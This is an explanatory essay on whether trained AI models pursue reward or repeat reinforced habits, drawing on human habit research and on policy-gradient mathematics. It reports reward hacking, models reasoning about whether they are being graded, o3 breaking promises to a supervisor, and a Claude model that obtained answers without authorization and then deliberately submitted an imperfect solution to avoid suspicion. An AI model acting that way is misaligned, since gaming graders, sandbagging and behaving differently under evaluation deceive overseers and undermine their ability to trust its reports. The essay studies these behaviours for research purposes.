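Collins simulated a simpler task to examine why people's slower learning looked like value learning for so long if it ignores whether an action succeeded. In the task, a learner chooses 50 times between two options. Option A gives a reward with some probability, such as 0.8, and option B gives one with the remaining probability, here 0.2.

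The simulated working memory stores only the most recent outcome of each option and favors whichever one was rewarded the last time it was chosen. The habit process strengthens the option the learner has just chosen, by the same rule whether or not it was rewarded. At the end, Collins examined the habit process's preference without memory's contribution. When memory had no influence on the choices, the habit process performed at chance on average, however good A was. When memory and habit had equal influence, the habit process came to favor A, and the better A was, the stronger the preference. A value learner's preference also grows stronger the better A is.

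A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the learner, guided by memory, chooses A 40 times and B 10 times. If habit strengths start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, A ends with a strength of 0.99 and B with 0.65. If the probability of each choice is proportional to the exponential of five times its strength, one of the settings Collins used, the habit process alone would now choose A about 84% of the time. The habit process forms this preference only from the number of times the learner chose each option, which reward affected through memory.

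In this simulation, the resemblance holds only if the run is fairly short. Collins's rule strengthens the chosen option without weakening the other, so after 400 choices of A and 100 of B, both strengths would be close to 1 and the preference would almost disappear. The rules used by Miller and colleagues and by Wagner and colleagues avoid this problem because they also weaken the unchosen options.

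Many studies of reward learning use tasks with only two options, which makes value learning hard to distinguish from a habit guided by memory. Both would lead a person to choose the better option increasingly often. With only one possible mistake, researchers cannot test which of several mistakes the person tends to repeat. A process that never registers reward can produce behavior that looks driven by it, as long as something else that responds to reward selects the actions often enough.

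## Do trained AI systems pursue reward or repeat what it strengthened?

The ambiguity that Collins found in people's choices also arises with AI systems. After training, a language model may write programs that pass nearly every test. It may have learned to pursue high scores, or training may have strengthened whatever behavior led to high scores, which the model now repeats without considering the score. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle about natural agents such as people. Whatever plays the role of reward in them should both supply the signals that update their behavior and be something they try to achieve, and it is not obvious that one thing can do both.

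### Why training might produce models that pursue reward

Suppose one of the tests for the date-sorting program mistakenly requires March to come before February. A model that tries to sort dates correctly fails that test, while one that tries to score well and notices what the test checks puts March first and passes. Training then strengthens whatever produced the passing program. More generally, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that whenever the scoring departs from what the developers wanted, a model that does what they wanted earns less reward than it could.

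Pursuing the score also works across tasks. A trick for passing one set of tests may be useless on the next, but working out what the grader (the process that scores the output) will reward nearly always helps. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts that further training with reward will make models more likely to find this strategy and rely on it. A language model can also get the idea of reward from the text it learned to predict as a base model, which includes plenty about tests, graders and reinforcement learning.

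A policy gradient does not plan or represent a goal, but the policy it produces might plan, as research on meta-learning (learning processes that produce other learning processes) shows. For example, a policy gradient could train two simulated mice to choose between a left and a right port. One port gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap on one trial in 50. The first mouse has no memory, so its policy is just a fixed probability of going left. After a swap, it behaves as before until further training changes its weights. The second mouse receives a record of its recent choices and their outcomes, and over thousands of swaps, training favors policies that use this record well.

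Suppose the second mouse was certain on the last trial that left was better. The chance that the ports have swapped since then is 2%. A dry visit is four times as likely at the worse port, so each dry visit to the left multiplies by four the odds that right is now better. Allowing for further swaps, the probability that right is better is about 8% after one dry visit, 29% after two and 63% after three. A well-trained mouse therefore switches after three dry visits in a row, with no change to its weights.

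A rule that only strengthens and weakens actions can produce a policy that responds quickly and sensibly to reward. A language model that runs tests on its own program and reads the results is in a similar position to the second mouse. But adjusting quickly does not prove that a policy is pursuing reward. The mouse might be estimating which port is more likely to give a reward, or it might have learned the rule "after three visits without a reward, switch", and either would lead to much the same choices. The meta-learning argument shows that training can produce a policy that pursues reward, but not that it usually does.

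### Reward as a cause of behavior, not its goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, set out the opposing view in 2022. Højmark and colleagues cite him for the point that a model can consistently earn high reward without having any concept of reward. Turner bases his argument on how reward works in policy gradient training. Suppose a robot puts trash in a can and its trainer presses a button that delivers reward. The update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If thoughts about the button played no part in the action, the update doesn't strengthen them. The robot may later learn what the button does, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button. Satisfaction has the same role in Thorndike's law of effect, where it strengthens the behavior that led to it.

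Turner accepts that training selects for high reward, but points out that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward. *Models Don't Get Reward* gives the example of a video game agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. "Go to the coin", "go right" and "get reward" had all produced the same behavior in training, so no one could tell from the agent's success there which of them it had learned.

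Turner also cites evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly pursue other things, such as food and friendship. The analogy is imperfect because our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to turn into a goal, whereas a language model has a concept of reward before training with reward begins.

A system that could tamper with its own reward might still not do so, for two further reasons. First, training cannot strengthen a kind of tampering that the system never tries, and the mathematical guarantees that a learner will find the best policy assume much more exploration than a real system can do. Second, a capable robot that cared about clearing trash would have a reason to leave the reward button alone, because being rewarded for pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead.

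*Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes this kind of training as selection rather than incentive. Asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do is a better comparison than giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. The breeding eventually produces dogs that sit on command, though no dog ever received a biscuit.

One objection from readers of the essay is that some training methods use a second network to estimate future reward, and this network often shares weights with the policy. Information about reward can then shape the policy's internals more directly than the breeding comparison suggests. The essay's author replied that the policy still never observes the reward when it acts. Both points can be true, because a language model could contain an estimate of reward without acting on it, like the trained learner that Greenstreet and colleagues simulated.

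The other objection is that training changes the current policy in small steps, whereas the word "selection" suggests a search through all possible policies for the one with the highest score. Training may never reach a high-scoring policy if the policies near it score badly. This also weakens the case for reward-pursuing models, because training may not find them even if they would score well. The author agreed that this was very much an open question.

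### Turner's restatement and predictions

By 2025, developers had seen many models cheat on programming tasks, and some readers took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. He replied that the common term "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming and reward optimization, and that his argument was only about reward optimization. He thought almost all of the cheating developers had seen was specification gaming.

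As evidence, Turner pointed to *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study in which researchers tried to lead the company's model Claude, step by step, toward rewriting the code that computed its reward. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. That rate is very low, given that researchers were nudging the model toward tampering. But the model tested is now several generations old, and the study measured only tampering, so it would have missed a model that pursued reward by ordinary means, such as guessing what the grader wanted.

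Turner recognized this gap, saying that nobody had experimental data on reward optimization without tampering, because different motives can produce identical behavior. He also did not think that a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working toward an answer, could settle the matter. If a model writes that it should do something to get higher reward, it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating stories about AI from its training text, wanting reward as a means to something else, or wanting reward for its own sake. Turner had argued only against the last of these.

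He also withdrew one of his original arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that a system early in its training would know nothing about reward, so training could not strengthen thoughts about reward at first, and by the time the system understood reward it would already care about other things. This argument may hold for a robot that learns everything from scratch, but a language model already understands reward when this stage of training begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward early on. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may have learned from their training text that smart AIs seek reward.

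He still expects that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he made two predictions that evidence could refute. The first fails if a published result shows a system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes higher reward without completing the task over completing the task without higher reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
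- The behavior came from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or from demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second prediction fails only if the first fails and there is good evidence that the model was not just acting out what it had read about badly behaved AI. For example, researchers might get the same result with a model whose training text never mentioned AI.

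### Models that reason about their graders

The clearest published record of how such reasoning develops comes from o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined o3 during a stretch of reward-based training meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given, such as hidden tests that might run after it submits a program.

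Metagaming grew more common over this stretch of training, both in tests of the model's honesty and obedience and in difficult engineering tasks. In the honesty and obedience tests, the share of responses in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, since metagaming rose steadily in a scenario about falsifying records while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

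The model's incentives also mattered. In one scenario, it learned that scoring above a threshold on a quiz would prevent its release. Over training, it reasoned more and more about whether it was being evaluated. This reasoning did not increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would prevent release.

The model did not misbehave more as it reasoned more about graders. In a scenario where it could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare in the training tasks. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes the model's thinking on such topics as containing so many layers of guesses about what others want it to think that it "permits nearly any interpretation" of the model's motives. The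 essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

Safety training had mixed effects on this reasoning. Between the end of this training stretch and the released version of o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses in the record-falsifying scenario, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. But metagaming barely changed on an impossible programming task (62.1% to 58.3%), and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the quiz scenario. Where metagaming fell, OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about graders or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

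Evidence from inside a network can help answer this question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two reports by Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. For Claude Fable 5, the network increasingly distinguished tasks that were easy to exploit for reward from those that were not. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. The suppression result is stronger evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation affected what the model did, but it does not show whether the model valued reward for its own sake.

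### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to get around the ambiguity by changing a model's beliefs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In one case, the styles were single and double quotation marks, which don't affect how a program runs. They then trained one copy of the model to predict these documents and another to predict versions with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

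The researchers chose this roundabout design for two reasons. A model that reads about the grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. And if the model learned only that the grader likes single quotation marks, it might conclude that everyone does and use them to please the user. Setting the grader against another authority rules out the explanation that the model is trying to please the user.

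In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its programming task. The researchers compared two checkpoints, or saved copies, of o3 from early and late in its training. One set of documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while leadership wants honesty, and another set said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
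|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Because rates near 0% or 100% can't go much lower or higher, the researchers usually compare log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In log-odds, the gap in the table grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The record-falsifying scenario gave a similar pattern.

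For coding style, the researchers tested four checkpoints on 14 sets of tasks, and on average the later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the preference changed comparatively little over training, so the late checkpoint had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was strong on short programming problems and in the promise-breaking scenario, but weaker and less certain on two other sets of tasks the researchers examined closely.

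To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open-weight model, each to please a different known authority: the grader, the user or leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on short programming problems. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favored the grader. They also acknowledge that they cannot rule out that unrelated differences between the documents favor one authority.

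The design partly resembles a devaluation test. Both change what an action will lead to, without letting the learner experience the new result, and then check whether the behavior changes. The main difference is that devaluation makes an outcome worthless, whereas these documents change which action the grader will approve. If the model had only learned to link a programming task with a coding style, neither kind of change should affect its behavior. The late checkpoint's behavior did change, so it seems to have been at least partly goal-directed on these tasks.

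These results are compatible with Turner's account of how training works. His revised argument allows that if thoughts about graders occurred early in training and led to high scores, a policy gradient would have strengthened them. But the results challenge the idea that what a model learns usually doesn't involve reward. They also provide some of the data that Turner had found missing on reward optimization without tampering.

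The experiments do not refute his first prediction. The late checkpoint kept its promise about 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, giving up the task for the grader's approval. That seems to contradict the prediction, but the early checkpoint also kept its promise 76% of the time under the same belief. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, because the early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before. The experiments also covered a narrow range of situations and did not test whether the model would interfere with the reward signal.

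One incident comes closer to meeting the condition about tampering. Højmark and colleagues describe a report by Anthropic in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model was deceiving whoever checks the score, but a single incident cannot establish a reliable preference. This evidence therefore does not refute Turner's first prediction, or the second, which can fail only if the first does.

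### Several motives behind the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris offer a way to analyze the dispute without assuming that either side is right. In their behavioral selection model, an AI system's choices come from many "cognitive patterns", or computations that influence what it does. The more the system's action probabilities would change without a pattern, the more influence that pattern has. Patterns gain influence when they cause behavior that training strengthens. A pattern can be a motivation, such as a tendency to favor whatever the system predicts will raise its score, or something as simple as always closing a bracket.

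Mallen and Shlegeris predict which patterns will gain influence by asking what each one would cause the model to do and whether those actions would lead training to strengthen that pattern. Suppose a model wants the reward recorded in a log file to be high. If it edits the file, the recorded number rises but the reward used in training does not, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation. If it passes the tests because that is the easiest way to raise the number, both rise and the motivation gains influence. Training can therefore strengthen a desire for something that has no effect on training, if the model satisfies the desire by doing what training rewards.

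Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could all lead to the highest possible reward and that produce the same behavior in training. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something closely tied to gaining influence through training. A *schemer* has a long-term goal and behaves well in training so that developers will deploy it and it can pursue that goal later. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives and routines that together happen to earn full reward, such as a liking for passing tests combined with a tendency to flatter users.

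An AI that pursues reward and one that repeats what reward strengthened could behave very differently after training. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), gives the example of a model that cheats on tests. If it cheats to get reward, a more capable version might find new and dangerous ways to get it. If it cheats out of a routine that worked on its training tasks, it is less likely to pursue reward competently in unfamiliar ways.

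Reward alone can't determine which kind of motivation develops, so other influences matter. Training strengthens a general motive on every task but strengthens a routine only on the kind of task it handles, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. But if developers use only a handful of scoring methods, one routine for each might be enough, and routines are quick because they require no reasoning about what will be rewarded. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a schemer needs extra reasoning to connect good behavior with its long-term goal. If training never uses the part of that reasoning that determines when to stop behaving well, that part might gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

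The order of events in training may matter too. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI system that tries a form of cheating early on, gets caught, and receives low scores. It may never try that again, even if a subtler version would later earn more reward. They accept that their model is of little use if training depends heavily on such chance events. In a follow-up, Mallen also stresses that the model leaves out how a system's own reflection might change its motives.

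Routines are at least a plausible explanation for much of the cheating by current systems. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests that naturally arising reward hacking is probably "rote and reflexive" rather than a fallback for when a model cannot reach some higher goal. But Højmark and colleagues found that two models trained to reward-hack sided with the grader more than the original models did. Averaged over three opposing authorities, the gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, though only from 2 to 15 in the other. Training that teaches specification gaming may therefore also give models a more general motivation to satisfy the grader.

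### How a value-free habit differs

A "rote" routine is a habit in the sense that it runs without regard to its present consequences. But in both Turner's account and the behavioral selection model, the routine became strong because it led to reward, whereas a value-free habit strengthens through repetition alone.

In the behavioral selection model, a pattern gains influence under a policy gradient if the actions it causes score well. If a value-free rule controlled learning instead, a pattern would gain influence just by causing its action often, so repetition would strengthen good and bad routines alike.

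The table below applies the three ideas, each in its pure form, to a language model that has learned to write long programs. The entries for value-free habits are inferences from the learning rules. A real system could combine all three.

| What changes | Model that pursues reward | Routine that reward strengthened | Value-free habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads that short programs now score better, but training has stopped | Writes shorter programs | Still writes long ones | Still writes long ones |
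| Training continues, and long programs now score below average | Writes shorter programs once it works out the new rule | Writes fewer long programs as low scores weaken the routine | Keeps writing long programs until something else makes it write short ones |
| Training continues, but every program gets the same score | Has no reason to change | Does not change | Becomes more attached to whatever it writes most often |

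The first row separates pursuing reward from the other two possibilities, and the experiments with o3 tested something close to it. Those experiments cannot distinguish a routine that reward strengthened from a value-free habit. The important evidence for telling these two apart is what happens to a behavior during further training, especially when reward does not favor it.

The answer depends largely on the learning rule. Behavior cloning is already close to repetition. A policy gradient can score only the actions a model tries, and whether frequent actions gain any advantage beyond being tried more often depends on the mathematics of the update.

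*Uninformative reward* provides a direct test. If a developer scores programs by flipping a coin, the scores cannot favor good programs over bad ones. Any consistent change in what the model writes must come from the learning rule or from what the model already tended to do. A value-free habit would strengthen the model's existing preferences. On Turner's account, random reward could not favor one kind of program, so a consistent change would need some further explanation.

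A model trained on self-produced data learns to imitate its own earlier choices. If developers keep only the programs that pass, reward still affects what the model learns through that selection. If they keep everything, training can reinforce the model's mistakes along with its successes, much as Collins found that people repeated their earlier errors.

A KL penalty pulls a model toward a reference policy. This pull, called *anchoring*, can make an old behavior look like a habit. Unlike a value-free habit, though, the pull toward an action does not get stronger each time the model takes it, as long as the reference policy stays fixed.

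*Persistence* is the hardest to interpret because old behavior can outlast a change in reward for several reasons. A reward-seeking model may not know about the change, and a routine may take time to weaken even when every update pushes against it. To show that a habit is value-free, researchers would need evidence that repetition itself slows the change in behavior. They could compare two behaviors that had earned the same reward but that the model had performed a different number of times, much as Wagner and colleagues did with people.

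## Where repetition enters the mathematics of AI training

The update rules for value-free habits and policy gradients are close relatives, and the rule for behavior cloning falls between them.

### Three update rules side by side

A policy can give each possible action a raw score, called a *logit*, and convert the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function. This makes each action's probability proportional to exp(z), where z is its logit. Raising one logit makes that action more probable and the others less probable. A language model assigns probabilities this way to tens of thousands of possible next pieces of text, or *tokens*.

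In the rules below, a is 1 for the action the learner took or copied and 0 for every other action, p is the probability the policy gives each action, and α is the learning rate.

| Rule | Update for each action in a situation | Source of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Value-free habit | H ← H + α × (a − H) | The animal's own choice, whichever controller favored it |
| Behavior cloning | z ← z + α × (a − p) | A recorded example |
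| Policy gradient | z ← z + α × advantage × (a − p) | The policy's own choice |

*Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* applies Miller and colleagues' habit rule to people's choices, starting every habit strength at 0.5 and using a softmax to convert strengths into choice probabilities. The cloning rule follows from calculus, because a − p, which is also an action prediction error, is the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of the recorded action. The policy gradient multiplies this error by the advantage, which scales the change and determines whether it strengthens or weakens the action.

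Unlike the other two rules, the habit rule compares the action with the current habit strength. Suppose a mouse has only habits, with a strength H of 0.6 for going left and 0.4 for going right, and it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(5H). It then goes left 73% of the time. Because this is more than 60%, the strength of going left tends to rise, and it settles only at about 0.99. If the scaling constant were 1 instead of 5, the mouse would go left just 55% of the time and its preference would fade. With two actions, a value-free habit amplifies any small lead when the constant is above 2.

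Cloning and policy gradients compare the action taken with the policy's actual probability of taking it. When a policy trains on its own choices, this comparison removes the advantage that frequent actions would otherwise have.

These equations treat each situation separately. But in a neural network, the same weights produce the logits for every prompt, so training on one task also changes the model's behavior on others. The examples below leave out this effect and treat a whole program as a single action.

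### What happens when every action earns the same reward

If a model clones its own samples, it copies actions that the policy has just chosen, so the cloning update is identical to a policy gradient in which every advantage is 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly describes ordinary fine-tuning on examples as reward-weighted training in which every example has a reward of +1. Researchers may still use different names for methods with the same update. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, classes the fitting of recorded actions as supervised learning even when the policy itself collected them.

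Suppose a model writes long programs (A) with probability 0.8 and short ones (B) with probability 0.2, and every program earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, one sample has these effects:

| Sampled program | Probability | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

When two actions, A and B, earn the same positive reward, each sample strengthens the action taken, as repetition strengthens a habit. But the model gives A a higher probability than B, so a sample of A produces a smaller error and a smaller update. If A is sampled four times as often as B, each of its updates is a quarter of the size, and the expected change is zero. The same cancellation occurs with any number of actions and any constant reward. If the reward is always −1, each sample weakens the action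 taken, and the average change is still zero.

The policy can drift even when its expected change is zero. Suppose the developer refits the policy to 100 of its own samples in each round, setting the new probability of A to A's share of the samples. On average, 80 samples are long programs, so the average probability of A stays at 0.8 however many rounds pass. But one round might produce 84, and the next round then starts from 0.84, with nothing pulling the probability back toward 0.8.

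A simple measure of the policy's diversity is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. It starts at 0.16 and would be zero if the model always wrote the same kind of program. Each refit to n samples multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 here, so expected diversity halves in about 69 rounds. Eventually, after roughly 100 rounds on average, all 100 samples are of one kind, and from then on the policy can produce only that kind. Because the average probability of A stays at 0.8 across runs, the policy must end up producing only A in 80% of runs and only B in 20%.

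Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift. It has no direction, because A's chance of winning depends only on how common it was at the start. Larger samples slow it down, and with 1,000 programs per round, expected diversity would take about 693 rounds to halve.

A habit moves in a consistent direction when it learns from another controller's choices. If a goal-directed controller makes a mouse choose port B on 70% of trials, the habit strength of B approaches 0.7 regardless of where it started. In Collins's simulation, the habit process came to favor the better option in this way once memory guided the choices. When a model trains on its own outputs, a filter on those outputs can serve the same function as the controller.

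### A filter that keeps only successes

Now suppose that long programs pass their tests 30% of the time and short ones 60%, and that the developer keeps only the programs that pass. Out of 100 samples, the model writes 80 long programs, of which 24 pass, and 20 short ones, of which 12 pass. The model then trains on the programs that passed, so the odds of a long program fall from 4 (80 to 20) to 2 (24 to 12). Apart from chance variation, the odds halve again in every later round.

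| Rounds of filtering | Odds of A to B | Probability of A | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% | 36% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 50% |

In the first round, two-thirds of the training examples are long programs, yet the model becomes less likely to write them. Whether an action becomes more likely depends on how its share of the data compares with the probability the policy already gave it. Reward selects the examples that the model learns to repeat, but the cloning rule itself does not include success.

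A filter can select only from what the model produces. If a third kind of program would pass 90% of the time but the model never writes it, its probability stays at zero. If the model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one.

The same reasoning gives any cloned dataset an implied reward, equal to an action's share of the data divided by the policy's probability of taking it. For a model's own unfiltered samples, the share equals the probability on average, so the implied reward is 1. After the filter, it is 0.83 for A (0.67/0.8) and 1.67 for B (0.33/0.2), in the same proportion as their success rates. If the data instead came from an expert who wrote only short programs, the implied reward for B would be 5 (1/0.2), or 100 if the model had given B a probability of 0.01. *On the Generalization of SFT* argues that the implicit reward in ordinary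 fine-tuning limits how well models generalize. It proposes multiplying each token's update by the model's probability for that token, which offsets the division by that probability.

In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) explain that, when most outputs earn nothing, fine-tuning on curated data maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward rather than the expected reward itself. One way to derive such a bound starts by multiplying each sample's reward by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which gives the new policy's expected reward. That ratio, x, is then replaced with 1 + log x, which is never larger. The two are equal when x is 1, but the gap widens as the policy moves. A doubled probability counts as only 1.69 times the original, and a quadrupled one as 2.39 times.

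In the programming example, always writing short programs gives the highest possible success rate, 60%. The policy that maximizes the bound still writes long ones 67% of the time, which is why one round of filtering stops at odds of 2. Further progress requires new samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also says that training without negative examples keeps a policy close to the one that produced the data. Qin and Springenberg's method reweights the examples to tighten the bound, and reached 66.7% on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

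### What a baseline changes

A policy gradient with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no baseline resembles the filter because failures have no effect. In 100 samples from the original policy, it strengthens A 24 times and B 12 times. Each success for A raises A's logit by 0.2α, while each success for B lowers it by 0.8α. The total change in A's logit is 24 × 0.2α − 12 × 0.8α = −4.8α, so B, the better action, gains despite having fewer successes.

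Subtracting the average reward of 0.36 as a baseline leaves this total at −4.8α, because it adds the same constant to every sample's score and that constant cancels as described above. But the baseline does change the effect of individual samples. A success now has an advantage of +0.64 and a failure −0.36. Without the baseline, choosing A strengthens A on average, and A declines overall only because B gains more when the model samples it. With the baseline, the average advantage of A is 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06, so choosing A tends to weaken A directly.

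Using a baseline matters most when the better action happens not to be sampled. If a model samples only long programs for a while, training without a baseline makes it more likely to write them each time one passes. With a baseline, the model tends to become less likely to write them as the failures accumulate.

Developers have traditionally used baselines to reduce the noise in the updates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that a baseline can also determine which action a policy ends up choosing. They compared pairs of baselines, one low and one high, that produced equally noisy updates. The low baselines led to what they call *committal behavior*, in which the policy strengthens whatever it has just done and quickly becomes nearly certain to repeat it. The policy kept trying alternatives for longer with the high baselines.

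### Early commitment to a worse action

Chung and colleagues' clearest example has two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline gives advantages of +2 and +1, so choosing the worse action strengthens it even though it earns nothing. They ran 100 simulations of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The policy settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs, from the lowest learning rate to the highest. Any baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this, because choosing the worse action would then weaken it.

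These simulations used the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides the change in the sampled action's logit by that action's probability. Under the plain rule, repeating a favored action has less effect as its probability p rises, because the error 1 − p shrinks. The natural gradient removes this safeguard. Chung and colleagues proved that under the plain rule, the probability of the better action in the two-action problem approaches 1 in the long run. In practice, though, they found that a policy trained with the plain rule and a low baseline could also remain near the worse action.

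Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) explain the difference in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* by asking how quickly a policy would become certain if it happened to choose the same inferior action every time. Suppose the chance of trying another action is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The probability that the policy has never tried another action is 1% after 99 steps and keeps falling toward zero. If the chance instead halves at each step, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, the policy has a 29% probability of never trying another action.

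Mei and colleagues prove that a method is guaranteed to find the best action only if the chance of trying something else shrinks no faster than roughly 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The plain policy gradient meets this condition, but the natural policy gradient does not. They also prove that without outside information about which actions are good, no method can both be guaranteed to find the best action and approach it faster than 1/t. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, is often interpreted as an approximation to the natural gradient. Mei and colleagues suggest that this explains why the results of such methods depend so much on the random starting point, and why it helps to run several copies and keep the best.

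Their proofs assume that rewards are positive and noise-free, and the main analysis uses no baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the natural gradient is also guaranteed to find the best action if the baseline is the policy's expected reward. Most methods for training language models with reward subtract a baseline of this kind, so early commitment is a greater danger for methods that learn only from successes.

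In the value-free habit model described earlier, habit strengths (H) cannot exceed 1. A mouse that chooses in proportion to exp(5H) would therefore still try the other port about once in 150 trials, even if it had always gone left. Logits have no upper limit, so AI training can produce a more rigid preference than the habit model does.

Chung and colleagues also tested a simulated agent in a building of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in nearby rooms and one worth 1 in the farthest. With the lowest baseline, the agent settled on behavior that reached no goal within the time limit. One remedy they propose is to collect data with a different policy, then correct for the difference between the two policies. If the sampling policy tries every action often enough, the trained policy reaches the best action whatever the baseline.

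### Learning only from successes or only from failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of successes and failures on language models separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on 7,500 problems with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from its correct answers, with a reward of +1, and another only from its incorrect answers, with a reward of −1. They compared both with standard methods, including GRPO, a policy gradient method that uses the average score of several answers to the same problem as its baseline.

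The table shows the percentage of problems that a model answered correctly at least once in 1 or 256 attempts. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
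| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct answers weighted at 10% | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Both kinds of training made the model more accurate on a single attempt. But the version trained on correct answers could no longer solve some problems that the base model could solve given enough attempts. That version's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its choices, fell quickly, while the entropy of the version trained on incorrect answers stayed close to the base model's. The AIME figures are less reliable than the MATH figures because the AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is only two problems.

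Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at individual tokens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a wrong step and 0.3 and 0.2 to two correct ones, X and Y. If it samples X and training rewards it, the logit of X rises by 0.7α, but that of Y falls by 0.2α even though Y was also correct. If it samples the wrong step and training penalizes it, the logit of the wrong step falls by 0.5α, while those of X and Y rise by 0.3α and 0.2α. (Zhu and colleagues' formula also multiplies each change by the probability of the sampled step, which does not affect the direction of the change.) Penalties therefore preserve both correct options. They also favor whichever alternative the model already preferred, so its earlier tendencies influence what replaces a mistake.

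This experiment is also comparable to the work on baselines because learning from correct answers in effect uses a baseline of 0, while learning from incorrect answers uses a baseline of 1. Making correct answers as probable as possible also makes incorrect answers as improbable as possible. The two objectives, as Zhu and colleagues write them, differ only by a constant, so they would train the model identically with unlimited samples and exact updates. The difference in results must come from the limited number of samples and the way the software applies the updates, including the several steps it takes on each batch.

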